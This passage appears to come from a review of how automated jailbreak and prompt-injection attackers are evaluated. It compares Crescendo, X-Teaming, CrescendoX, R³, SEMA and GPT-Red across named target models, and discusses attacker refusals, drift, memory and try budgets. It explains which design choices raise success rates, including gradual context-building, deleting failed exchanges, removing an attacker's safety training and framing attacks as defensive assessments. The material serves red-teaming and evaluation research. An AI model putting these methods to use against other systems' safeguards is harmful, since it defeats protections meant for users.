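Safety training can have a large effect. The four outliers (the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B) resisted attacks far better than their exam scores would predict. For Llama-2-7B, the fitted attack success rate is under 2% when the attacker and target are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the Llama 2 models refuse too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that Llama 3 8B may have been trained against attacks like those in the study. Later Llama models returned to the general trend.

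Multi-turn results show similar differences between model families. Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo on 21 targets with a fixed budget and judge. It succeeded on 73% of goals against Gemini 3 Flash but only 21% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Within a family, the more capable model was not always harder to attack. Crescendo's success rate was lower against GPT-5 (25%) than against GPT-4o (79%), but of the two Claude models tested, the larger, Sonnet 4.5, was easier to attack (31%). Llama 3 70B was also easier to attack (69%) than Llama 3 8B (58%). Zhang and colleagues warn that the figures for closed models may partly reflect safeguards around the model.

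*PsychoPass* (2026) used a weaker attacker, Llama-3.1-8B, in 7,525 Crescendo attacks on four targets. The success rate was lowest against the largest target, gpt-oss-120b, at 48%. It was 69% against Llama-3.1-8B itself, 80% against Mistral Small 3.2 and 81% against Qwen2.5-7B. The result for gpt-oss-120b fits the capability-gap account. The result for Mistral Small does not, because the model has 24 billion parameters, three times as many as the attacker, yet the attacks succeeded more often against it than against Llama-3.1-8B. Because the four targets come from four different developers, these results cannot separate the effect of capability from that of safety training.

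### Exam scores and attacking skill

MMLU-Pro scores are only a proxy for the ability to attack. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in social-science and related subjects, such as psychology, health and philosophy, than in science and engineering. They speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasion. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. More capable models do better in nearly every subject, so all the correlations are high, and multiple-choice questions about psychology don't test whether a model can persuade anyone.

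Specialised training is a more serious problem for the proxy. A developer can train a model to attack without making it much better at exams, and Panfilov and colleagues accept that their framework might miss the resulting jump in strength. In 2025 they took some reassurance from the fact that attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer ones. *SEMA-Auto* weakens that reassurance, because its trained attacker had an average success rate of 59.6%, with one attempt per HarmBench goal, against four targets that included GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

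OpenAI's GPT-Red is a cleaner test because it can be compared with GPT-5.5, the model it came from. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker by reinforcement learning against a varied group of models that were learning to resist, and mixed in ordinary tasks to preserve its general abilities. Most of their tests concern prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the target reads while doing a task for someone else.

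In one test, GPT-Red and a GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's additional training each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten scenarios. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but then GPT-5.5 stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. The researchers ran each attacker three times, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Still, one attacker was stronger than the other even though they shared a starting model and presumably had similar exam scores, and a test using only the easy scenarios would not have shown this.

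Wallace and colleagues also trained the attacker while keeping the target fixed. The attacker became better against that target but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack. A trained attacker may therefore be strong against some targets and weak against others, and a single score can't show that variation.

### Reasoning models and other recent attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested multi-turn attacks by models that reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying. Four such models each held ten-turn conversations with nine targets about 70 harmful goals. The attackers received one set of instructions, including advice on persuasion and handling refusals, and then worked without supervision. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5 and were supposed to give a 5 only to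 detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

DeepSeek-R1 reached the maximum score on 90% of the goals, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 13%. These figures appear to count a goal if at least one of the nine targets gave a top-scoring reply, so they are much higher than the rate for a typical attacker-target pair. The headline success rate of 97.14% pools all 36 pairs, and means that 68 of the 70 goals drew a maximum score from at least one of them. Claude 4 Sonnet gave a top-scoring reply on only two goals (2.86%) across all four attackers.

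As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason before it replies. On a random subset of goals, only four of 900 target replies received the maximum score. They conclude that reasoning is essential for a high success rate, but they tested only one model without it. Qwen3 235B does reason, yet its average harm score was 0.55, compared with 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target or lost track of its role as the attacker. The instructions also mattered, since the reasoning models did not seem able to succeed when told only briefly to jailbreak the target. Reasoning probably helps an attacker that can stay on task, but this experiment does not show that it is necessary or sufficient.

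In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had each of three leading models attack itself and the other two. In each of 21 scenarios, the target does a job such as reviewing expenses, and the attacker controls part of the material the target works on. The attacker has up to 15 tries and remembers the earlier ones, while the target starts afresh each time. This makes the test adaptive, although the target never takes part in a long conversation. Each percentage below comes from 105 attacks.

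| Attacker | Target: Claude Opus 4.6 | Target: GPT-5.4 | Target: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini look equally robust when GPT-5.4 is the attacker, but when Gemini is the attacker, Gemini's rate is more than three times that of GPT-5.4. The choice of attacker can therefore change how the targets compare as well as the overall level. Part of the difference could be chance, because each combination of attacker, target and scenario had only five attacks.

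Jain and colleagues repeated three scenarios with 20 attacks per attacker-target pair. In one, the target decides whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker writes a rebuttal that claims false authority. As the target, Gemini accepted the paper in 15 of 20 attacks by Gemini, 11 of 20 by Opus, and none of 20 by GPT-5.4. A tester who had only GPT-5.4 would have missed a weakness that the other two attackers exploited more than half the time.

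A lack of general ability in GPT-5.4 is unlikely to explain this. Jain and colleagues note that an attacker's own refusals limit what it can discover, and GPT-5.4 may have refused to write some of the attacks. Panfilov and colleagues removed refusals before measuring, so their curve describes how well a model can attack when it does not refuse. Exam scores are probably a poorer guide to how well commercial models attack with their safety training intact.

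Different attackers also find different successful inputs. Against each target, the three attackers together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, although they used three times as many attacks. More attempts by the best attacker would have produced some of the extra inputs, but the comparison does not show how many.

### How robustness figures age

A deployed model can become easier to attack without changing, because the models available to attack it improve. In the worked example, a stronger attacker raised the target's ASR from 30% to 59%. If that attacker came out a year after the first test, the 30% figure would still be correct for that test but would underestimate the current risk. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model appears. Hagendorff and colleagues use the term "alignment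 regression" for the possibility that each generation of models weakens the safeguards of earlier ones.

GPT-Red's development provides some direct evidence of ageing. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues saved copies of the attacker and the target at successive stages of training, then tested them against each other. Later attackers were better against almost all the saved targets, including those from early in training. The full-scale GPT-Red's attacks also succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones, but this is weaker evidence of ageing because the comparison varies the target, not the attacks. To measure how much an old figure has aged, a tester has to run a new attacker against the old target.

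Developers can also use a new attacker to strengthen the next target. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks by GPT-Red, which then succeeded in fewer than 4% of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in a set of scenarios held out from training. The low rate is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence of robustness to attackers not used in training. GPT-5.6 did, however, also resist essentially all of a separate set of attacks written by people.

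The capability-gap formula will also become less reliable as attackers improve. The strongest attacker in the study scored 0.62 on MMLU-Pro, so predictions for much stronger attackers are extrapolations. The exam also measures capability less precisely near its maximum score. With a slope of 1.73, raising an attacker's score from 0.45 to 0.47 multiplies the predicted odds of success by 1.15, while raising it from 0.88 to 0.90 multiplies them by 1.43. Small errors in the exam scores of the best models would therefore produce larger errors in the predicted ASR, and testing directly with the current attacker would be safer than relying on a prediction.

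## Attackers that refuse or lose track of the goal

Even a capable attacker model may refuse to write an attack because of its own safety training. The target then receives nothing, but if the program still counts the turn, it credits the target with resisting an attack.

In preliminary trials for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. GPT-4 would refuse less often under some instructions. Russinovich and colleagues noted that it sometimes refused when acting as the attacker in Crescendo, but it still succeeded on nearly every goal. Crescendo's harmless opening questions probably make the task seem less objectionable, and with ten runs per goal, the attacker can lose many turns to refusals and still succeed.

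*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from X-Teaming, reports a similar problem with a newer model. Llama-3.3-70B, used as the attacker, produced usable attacks on only 16% to 21% of 100 goals, depending on the target. If a tester counted the other goals as failures, the ASR could not exceed those percentages. Against Phi-3.5-mini, the ASR would be at most 21%, while the same program with compliant Qwen3 attackers succeeded on 86% of goals.

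Llama's refusals took two forms. Sometimes it declined openly and ignored the required output format, so the program could not continue. At other times it filled in every field correctly but wrote a message with no attack in it, and it and the target then had a long, harmless conversation. A program can easily count the open refusals, but the harmless conversations are worse for measurement because they look like successful resistance by the target in the results.

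### What lost turns do to the success rate

Suppose each real attack succeeds with probability p, the attacker model refuses on a share r of turns, and the conversation has T turns. Then

ASR = 1 − [1 − p(1 − r)]^T

Suppose an attacker has ten turns, and each turn on which it doesn't refuse has an independent 10% chance of succeeding. The attack success rate (ASR) is then 65% if the attacker never refuses, 52% if it refuses on 30% of turns, and 14% if it refuses on 85%, even though the target is equally robust in all three cases.

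The formula assumes that every real attack has the same chance of success whatever came before it, and that a refusal on one turn is independent of refusals on other turns and of how well the missing attack would have worked. In practice, refusals probably cluster, since an attacker that objects to a goal once is likely to object again. In the extreme case, it refuses some goals on every turn and never refuses the others. The ASR also depends on how the program responds to a refusal. ADVERSA ends a conversation after two attacker refusals in a row, so the attacker also loses its remaining turns. The table shows the ASR in each case, again with p = 0.1 and ten turns.

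| Share refused | Independent refusals | Independent, stopping after two in a row | All refusals on the same goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 30% | 52% | 40% | 46% |
| 85% | 14% | 4% | 10% |

With a large turn budget, an attacker can refuse often and still have a high any-of-K success rate. Ten Crescendo runs of ten rounds each give 100 turns per goal. With that many turns, an attacker that independently refused 85% of the time would still succeed on 78% of goals.

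### The ADVERSA pilot

To avoid GPT-4's refusals, Owiredu-Ashley fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on about 10,700 examples to make a dedicated attacker. In the main pilot, it pursued five goals against each of three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2), in one conversation of up to ten turns per goal and target. The same three models also judged the attacks, scoring every reply from 1 (hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance). An attack succeeded if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5. The attacker reads the target's replies but never sees the judges' scores.

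Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, two against Claude and one against each of the others. Three succeeded on the first turn and one on the second. In the other 11, scores settled at or near refusal by the later turns.

The fine-tuned attacker refused three times across two conversations, both with Gemini. *ADVERSA* tentatively suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals triggered what remained of the attacker's safety training. If so, attacker refusals could distort comparisons between targets as well as the overall ASR. A target whose wording triggered these refusals would face fewer attacks than the others, even if the tester used the same attacker agent on all of them.

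The evidence for this is thin because only two conversations contained refusals, and two conversations picked at random from the 15 would share a target 29% of the time. The effect on Gemini's score was probably small too. The paper says that Gemini lost three of ten possible turns, but its averages imply 41 turns across the five Gemini conversations, so the loss was about 7%. Across all targets, the attacker succeeded four times in 112 real attacks. At that rate, three more attacks would have had about a 10% chance of producing another success. The chance was probably lower, since no attack succeeded after the second turn.

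Fifteen conversations are too few to rank these targets, even with an attacker that never refused. The rates of 40% for Claude and 20% for Gemini differ by a single conversation, and one success in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%. Owiredu-Ashley acknowledges this and had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them. The pilot's firmest result about refusals is that fine-tuning an attacker does not necessarily eliminate them.

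### Attacker drift

An attacker can also keep writing messages but stop pursuing the goal. Owiredu-Ashley saw this in earlier runs of up to 30 turns. After about 15 turns, his attacker gradually dropped its objective and copied the target's friendly, helpful tone. By turns 20 to 30, it was thanking the target for its insights and no longer asking for anything harmful.

He attributes this drift to a mismatch between training and use. The attacker had learned mainly from single messages, in which all the text was adversarial. In a long conversation, more and more of the text is the target's polite prose, and the attacker's writing becomes more like it. This is plausible, but he did not test it against alternatives or report how many conversations drifted. His training sources also included a generator of multi-turn conversations, so the mismatch is less clear-cut than he suggests.

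Models also lose track of harmless goals, so fine-tuning on single messages can't be the only cause. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (Mehri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied models that play customers, for instance to book flights or return purchases. The models failed at 10% to 40% of the parts of their assigned goals. In a sample of about 50 conversations, 33% of the failures involved forgetting or confusing parts of the goal, and 21% involved ending the conversation too early or too late.

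When an attacker drifts from its goal, the target can look more robust than it is. The target answers a friendly message harmlessly, and the judge gives a low score, as it would if the target had resisted an attack. ADVERSA's low scores in later turns could partly reflect weaker attacks, but checking this would require the transcripts.

Hagendorff and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1 often refused to continue once it recognised that the target had complied, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to thank the target and stop asking questions. Stopping doesn't affect the result if the program has already recorded a success. But these researchers counted only the maximum harm score as a success, so an attacker that withdrew after a partly harmful answer could no longer reach it.

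Qwen3 235B, the attacker that often revealed its plans, sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak instead of causing it. The nine targets refused 2,003 times in conversations with Qwen3 and 801 times in conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who saw only the Qwen3 results would think the same targets were much more cautious.

Owiredu-Ashley responded to drift by cutting the limit to ten turns and telling the attacker not to mirror the target's tone. The shorter limit avoids the turns where he had seen drift, but the test no longer measures robustness in longer conversations. Another approach is to remind the attacker of its goal. Mehri and colleagues gave their simulated customers an updated summary of what they had and had not achieved before every message, which raised success by up to 5.4 percentage points. Further training increased the gain to up to 14.1 points. *AMT-X* inserts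 the current phase's objective into the attacker's instructions at each turn. This should help against drift within a phase, but when a phase runs out of turns, the program makes the attacker abandon that objective and start on the next.

### How the remedies change the measurement

The simplest remedy for refusals is to choose an attacker with little safety training. Panfilov and colleagues note that earlier studies often used Vicuna-13B or Mixtral-8x7B for this reason. This avoids losing turns to refusals, but the attacker may be less capable. Vicuna-13B scores about 0.25 on MMLU-Pro, against 0.62 for the strongest attacker in the capability-gap study. Hagendorff and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V3 as their control attacker because its weak safety training made refusals unlikely, but it was unsuccessful.

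Some testers keep a safety-trained attacker and change how they describe the task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) presents the task to the attacker as a defensive security assessment. It also gives low scores to the *target*'s refusals, to steer the search away from attacks that trigger safety filters. Describing the task as defensive may make the attacker more willing, but it also makes the attack success rate depend on how persuasive the tester's instructions are. Rahman and colleagues rewrote their instructions and got fewer messages from Llama that contained no attack, but not few enough to make Llama usable as an attacker.

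Specially tuned attackers are more likely to be both willing and able to attack. *ADVERSA* used one, and *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) describes another. Its developers first fine-tuned a model on attack conversations, partly to loosen its safety constraints, and then used reinforcement learning over whole conversations with a target. The reinforcement learning gives the attacker practice in holding a goal across several turns, practice that Owiredu-Ashley's attacker largely lacked. After both stages, any improvement over the original model mixes the effects of fewer refusals and greater skill.

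Even tuning meant only to remove refusals can change an attacker's capability. After this tuning, Panfilov and colleagues' attackers scored about the same on MMLU-Pro, but many became worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests compliance with explicit requirements such as length and format, Qwen2.5-72B fell from 0.75 to 0.57 and Qwen2.5-7B from 0.61 to 0.43, while Llama-3.3-70B did not change. Some of the smallest models produced incoherent or repetitive text. An attacker has to follow long instructions and a fixed output format, so stable MMLU-Pro scores may understate how much the tuning weakens it. Because the drop on IFEval varies between models, removing refusals may change how attackers rank.

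Tuning can also inflate the ASR. Some of Panfilov and colleagues' tuned attackers answered the harmful question themselves. If an attacker then asks the target to rephrase that answer, a judge may record a success although the target has added nothing of substance. When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red to get past safety refusals, they rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden content and asked only for a superficial change, such as a translation. They also rejected attacks that did not resemble a plausible user's conversation.

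A tester can instead leave the attacker unchanged and report its refusals separately. *ADVERSA* does this by flagging each refused turn in its logs. Refusal rates broken down by target and goal would show whether the attacker treated the targets equally. They would also help explain results like GPT-5.4's weak performance as an attacker in Jain and colleagues' experiment.

Separate reporting also lets a tester correct for refusals. Under the independence assumption, the tester can solve the formula above for p and calculate what the ASR would have been without them. The correction is reasonably accurate when refusals are rare, but it magnifies small measurement errors when they are common. At an 85% refusal rate, an observed ASR of 14% gives a corrected figure of 65%, but observed rates of 10% and 18% give 52% and 75%. No formula can recover results for goals that the attacker refused every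 time.

A more direct approach is to replace any turn in which the attacker model fails to write an attack. The program prompts the model again until it does, and counts only messages that reach the target. The evaluation then measures the chance of success within ten real attacks. At an 85% refusal rate, each real attack would take an average of 6.7 requests to the attacker model, but no extra calls to the target.

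Replacement can skew the results because the attacks that the attacker does complete may not be typical. Rahman and colleagues found that the attacks Llama completed were usually weak, because it tended to refuse when a stronger one was needed. If each replacement attack had a 0.05 probability of success, compared with 0.10 for a willing attacker's, ten attacks would give an ASR of 40% instead of 65%. The program must also recognise messages that contain no attack, or it will count them as real attacks.

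A dedicated attacker therefore seems the best choice for estimating a target's robustness, provided the tester checks the attacker's general abilities after tuning and still logs refusals and drift. The main objection is that such a model is dangerous to distribute. Partly for this reason, Rahman and colleagues decided not to remove safety training from their attackers, and they argue for controlled facilities where approved researchers could use such models.

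### Refusals as part of the threat

One can also argue that testers should leave the refusals in. A person who tries to use GPT-4 to attack another model will encounter GPT-4's refusals, so an ASR measured without them overstates what that person could do. Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to make their models harder to jailbreak and also to prevent them from acting as jailbreak agents. On this view, a refusal by the attacker model is a safeguard that worked, and the test should count it.

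This is a reasonable position if the goal is to estimate the chance that someone using a particular attacker model, as its developer supplies it, will succeed against the target. It is much less convincing as a measure of the target's robustness. A misuser can rephrase a refused request, switch to a more willing model, or use an open model without its safety training, and the target's developer controls none of these choices. If GPT-4's refusals keep the ASR at 14% and a willing attacker of similar ability would reach 65%, the target's developer should plan for 65%.

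## Planning, adaptation and memory

Two attackers can use the same capable, compliant model and still get very different success rates. The program around the model controls how it plans a conversation, what happens after a refusal and what information it gets about earlier failures, and each of these can change the success rate.

Zhang and colleagues fixed the budget and the judge and replaced Crescendo's modules one at a time to find out which matter most. They first tried the prompt generators from Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorAttack and X-Teaming. They kept the best generator, then tested the refinement modules in the same way, followed by flow control. Qwen-2.5-32B wrote the attacks in every version, and GPT-4o was both the target and the judge. Each attack had at most five turns, three retries per turn and 20 exchanges with the target.

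Prompt generation made the most difference. Crescendo's generator was the best of the five, and replacing it lowered ASR substantially, while changing refinement or flow control had a moderate effect. This makes sense, because refinement can only repair a message the generator has written, and flow control can only choose which conversations to continue. In their own experiments, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) similarly found that success depends more on how deliberately an attack spreads its harmful purpose across turns than on extra context or queries.

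### CrescendoX

Zhang and colleagues then built CrescendoX by combining Crescendo's generator with X-Teaming's refinement and flow control. They ran CrescendoX, Crescendo and X-Teaming on 159 HarmBench goals against 21 targets, with the same limits as before and no restarts. CrescendoX had the highest ASR on 19 of the targets. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, it succeeded on ten and five fewer goals than Crescendo, respectively. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

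| Target | Crescendo | X-Teaming | CrescendoX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.9% | 40.3% | 63.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 49.7% | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 23.3% | 65.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.8% | 3.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 18.2% |
| Average of all 21 targets | 55.5% | 50.7% | 71.0% |

CrescendoX more than doubled the ASR against Qwen 3.5 Flash without a new technique or a better attacker model. Rearranging existing components can therefore lower a target's measured robustness, and it can also change how targets rank. Under Crescendo, Qwen 3.5 Flash looks about as robust as Claude Sonnet 4.5, but under CrescendoX it fails more than two and a half times as often as Sonnet.

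Refinement and flow control probably matter more than the earlier module-by-module experiment suggests. CrescendoX differs from Crescendo only in these two modules, and from X-Teaming only in the generator and its accompanying strategy. Against GPT-4o, the new refinement and flow control raised Crescendo's ASR by 5.7 percentage points, which fits the description "moderate". Averaged over all 21 targets, they raised it by 15.6 points, while Crescendo's generator and strategy raised X-Teaming's ASR by 20.4 points. The module-by-module experiment used only GPT-4o as a target, and Crescendo already succeeded against it so often that other modules had little room to help.

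Some of their contribution may come from using more of the budget. In MT-JailBench, Crescendo's flow control retries only after an outright refusal, whereas X-Teaming's retries whenever the score fails to beat the best so far. Both Crescendo and CrescendoX have a limit of 20 exchanges, but if a target gives five evasive replies, Crescendo stops after five exchanges, while CrescendoX can use all 20.

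Zhang and colleagues also ran CrescendoX against three published defences. Two rewrite text entering or leaving the target, and the third is a guardrail that tracks the whole conversation. The ASR on Llama 3 70B was 89% without a defence and 79% to 84% with one. On GPT-4o, it was 84% without a defence and 80% to 86% with one. These defences evidently do little against this attacker, though they might do better against a weaker one.

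### Planning in advance or reading the replies

The Crescendo and X-Teaming generators write each message after reading the target's last reply, while the other three generators in the module experiment begin with a script. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading the replies may explain why the first two did better. Their experiment can't establish this because it compared only five generators, which also differ in other ways, but there is a plausible mechanism.

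*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) compares the attacker's messages in successful and failed conversations, using a separate model to label each message safe, controversial or unsafe. In the successful conversations, the attacker clearly tends to build up context first. A message that works once the context is in place can trigger a refusal if it comes too early. An attacker that plans in advance has to guess when the target will be ready, which may vary between targets. An attacker that reads the replies can hold that message back, or approach the subject another way if the target deflects.

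*Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2026) argues that attackers like Crescendo, which improvise turn by turn, often drift into irrelevant topics because they have no higher-level plan. X-Teaming has such a plan, but Crescendo's generator beat X-Teaming's on all 21 targets when both used the same refinement and flow control. A plan therefore does not seem necessary in five-turn conversations, though it might help more in longer ones, where attackers have more time to drift.

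The main argument for planning in advance comes from SEMA, the trained attacker that never receives the target's replies. Its plans take few model calls to run, because a five-message plan needs five replies from the target and no further calls to the attacker model or an in-loop judge. Saved plans are also easy to repeat, since only the target and the final judge can vary between runs.

SEMA also appears to be much stronger. Feng and colleagues report that it averaged 80.1% on AdvBench, compared with 39.9% for Crescendo and 36.0% for X-Teaming on the same three targets. However, this comparison doesn't test planning against adaptation, because none of these attackers could respond to what the target said during the test. The researchers let each adaptive attacker talk to one model, usually GPT-4.1-mini, then replayed its messages to the targets. They also switched off ActorAttack's optional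 rewriting.

It is unclear how much the adaptive attackers lost when their messages were reused against other targets. Crescendo's messages succeeded on 48.5% of goals against GPT-4.1-mini, the model they were written for, but on only 36.0% and 35.2% against the other two targets, as one would expect if adaptation is specific to the target. But X-Teaming's messages, which were adapted to GPT-4o, succeeded more often against GPT-4.1-mini (44.2%) than against GPT-4o (35.8%).

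SEMA's advantage probably comes from reinforcement learning, not from ignoring the target's replies. Feng and colleagues also trained an attacker only to imitate its own successful plans. It too wrote its messages in advance, but its average ASR was 31.0%, lower than Crescendo and X-Teaming achieved even with replayed messages. SEMA also depends on feedback, but only during training, when its reward came from the replies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three targets.

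This suggests that an attacker may need replies mainly to discover which messages work. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested a similar idea in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*. They took successful conversations by X-Teaming and by TROJail, a trained attacker, and removed messages from the beginning. They sent the remaining messages, unchanged, in a new conversation where the target wrote new replies. If the shortest ending that recovers the original score (within a small tolerance) has *k* attacker messages and the original conversation had *j*, the ratio *k*/*j* measures the fraction of the attacker's messages that was still needed.

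For 111 successful five-turn attacks by X-Teaming, the average ratio was 0.51. For two-turn attacks it was 0.73, so the last message alone was enough in about 54% of cases. The early turns were therefore often unnecessary once the attacker had found the later messages, though Wei and colleagues point out that they may have been needed to find those messages. A tester could use an adaptive attacker to find strong messages and replay them as a fixed test, but the fall in Crescendo's ASR on other targets suggests that such a test could favour targets unlike the one used for the search.

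### Remembering what failed

An attacker that can retry needs some record of what it has tried, such as Crescendo's private list of refused questions. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker called R³ that keeps a fuller record. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for risk. If the score does not beat the best so far, the program normally deletes the exchange from the target's history. A separate model then updates the attacker's short summary of what it tried, why that failed and which approaches remain open.

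The researchers compared the full attacker with versions that each lacked one feature. Each version had five runs per goal with at most 20 queries per run, and deleted exchanges counted towards the limit. The table shows the share of goals on which at least one run succeeded.

| | Program deletes failed exchanges | Program keeps failed exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker remembers failures | 51.1% | 35.6% |
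| Attacker does not remember failures | 36.1% | Not tested |

Memory of earlier failures raised the success rate by 15 points when the program also deleted the failed exchanges. The form of the memory seems to matter less. The rate was 48.3% when the attacker read the full remaining conversation and the judge's explanation of each failure instead of a summary. Without memory of the failures, the attacker used about 24% more tokens than the full version, perhaps because it kept trying similar messages.

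The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Each figure is an average of two experiments, and one of those experiments seems to have used only 15 tasks, since its published rates move in steps of 6.7 points. A different result on one of those tasks would shift the average by 3.3 points, which is more than the difference between the two forms of memory. The 15-point gap is much less likely to be due to chance.

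Novikova and colleagues also argue that memory can make up for a weaker attacker model. Against GPT-4o, R³ with Mistral Small succeeded on 36.7% of HarmBench goals, while the best of three rival methods with Mistral Large reached 15.6%. But their version of Crescendo with Mistral Large succeeded on only 6.7% of goals in five runs, whereas Crescendo succeeded on 78.6% in one run against the same target in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The attacker models and judges differ, but the gap is large enough that the rival methods may have been performing well below their potential. The comparison between versions of R³ is therefore better evidence of memory's effect.

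A summary can also cause attacker drift. In some failed attacks, the attacker kept redirecting the conversation, and the summary recorded the new topic as the productive direction. The summary then emphasized recent progress over the original goal.

The messages kept in the *target's* context also affect whether an attack succeeds. Wei and colleagues gave unsuccessful five-turn attacks another five turns. When X-Teaming continued from the full transcript, its ASR rose by an average of 8.8 points across six targets. The gain was 10.5 points when it returned to the highest-scoring turn with all the earlier history, and 17.4 when it returned to that turn with only the messages needed to reproduce its score. Old exchanges can evidently hinder an attack even when none of them is a refusal. Finding the shorter history requires extra replays against the target, so the ten-turn count understates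 the number of calls the attacker makes.

### When parts depend on each other

The R³ results show how changing one part at a time can mislead. Removing memory from the full attacker lowers its success rate by 15.0 points, and removing deletion lowers it by 15.5, but the two features together may contribute much less than the sum of about 30 points. If the untested version with neither feature also succeeds on about 36% of goals, the two together add about 15 points and either one alone adds nothing. A researcher who added one feature at a time to that version would then conclude that both were useless, while one who removed them one at a time from the full attacker would conclude that both were essential.

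Zhang and colleagues' module experiment has the same limitation. Five versions of each of three modules make 125 possible attackers, and their procedure tests about 13. They tested every rival generator with Crescendo's refinement and flow control modules, which may have favoured Crescendo's own generator because it was designed to work with them. A scripted attacker might have done better with a refinement module built to repair scripts. They say they did not mean to search every combination, and CrescendoX's results show that their procedure can find a strong attacker, but it is less reliable for measuring how much each module contributes.

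How well an attacker's design works can also depend on the target's environment. Dou and Yang repeated their tests after giving the target access to simulated tools. X-Teaming's ASR fell from 76.0% to 55.5%, while ActorAttack's rose from 51.0% to 56.0%, which erased X-Teaming's 25-point lead. ActorAttack's rise could easily be chance, since it gained 42 goals and lost 32. X-Teaming's fall is much clearer, with 64 goals lost and 23 gained. Dou and Yang think tool calls interrupt the gradual build-up that X-Teaming relies on. If so, a module that helps against a chatbot may help much less against the same model working as an agent.

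Testing all 125 combinations on 159 goals could take almost 400,000 exchanges with each target, but a smaller experiment would still help. The Crescendo and X-Teaming generators can each be paired with either attacker's refinement and flow control, and Zhang and colleagues report three of these four pairings for 20 of their 21 targets. The missing one is X-Teaming's generator with Crescendo's refinement and flow control. Testing it would take at most 3,180 exchanges per target and would show whether X-Teaming's refinement and flow control help both generators or mainly Crescendo's.

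## Budgets of turns, retries and restarts

Some of CrescendoX's success may come from using more of its 20 permitted exchanges than Crescendo does. The same uncertainty affects many comparisons between attackers, because a longer search usually finds more successes even if the attack is no better.

A multi-turn attacker's turn limit caps the length of the conversation that the target sees. Its retry limit caps how often it can replace a message within a turn, and its restart limit caps how many new conversations it can open about the same goal, often with a new strategy for each. Because these limits multiply, an attacker with five turns, four attempts per turn (the first message and three retries) and ten strategies could call the target 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 times for one goal, although no conversation would exceed five turns. Reporting only the turn limit therefore greatly understates how much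 the attacker can search.

An extra turn gives the attacker more context to build on, a retry removes a refusal from the conversation, and a restart gives the attacker a target with no memory of earlier failures. Each also produces another reply that the judge might accept. If one accepted reply is enough for a goal to count as a success, extra tries can raise the success count but not lower it.

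### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that each try at a goal succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so K tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(success within K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and about 98% for 392, even though the attack is equally good in all three cases. A much better attack that succeeds 20% of the time would look three times worse with one try than the 1% attack with 90.

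The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The comparison reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), both against Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the target samples words. It drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, which gave it 392 chances per goal. GCG searches for text to append to the request, and it had one chance, with the text it reached after 500 steps. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have tested 392 of GCG's 500 intermediate versions.

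The formula holds for one goal at a time, and goals differ in difficulty. If each of 100 goals has a 1% chance of success per try, an attacker that makes 90 tries at each goal should achieve about 60 of them. If ten goals have a 10% chance and the other 90 have none, the average chance per try is still 1%, but the same attacker should achieve only those ten. The average success rate of a single try therefore does not determine the any-of-K rate across a set of goals.

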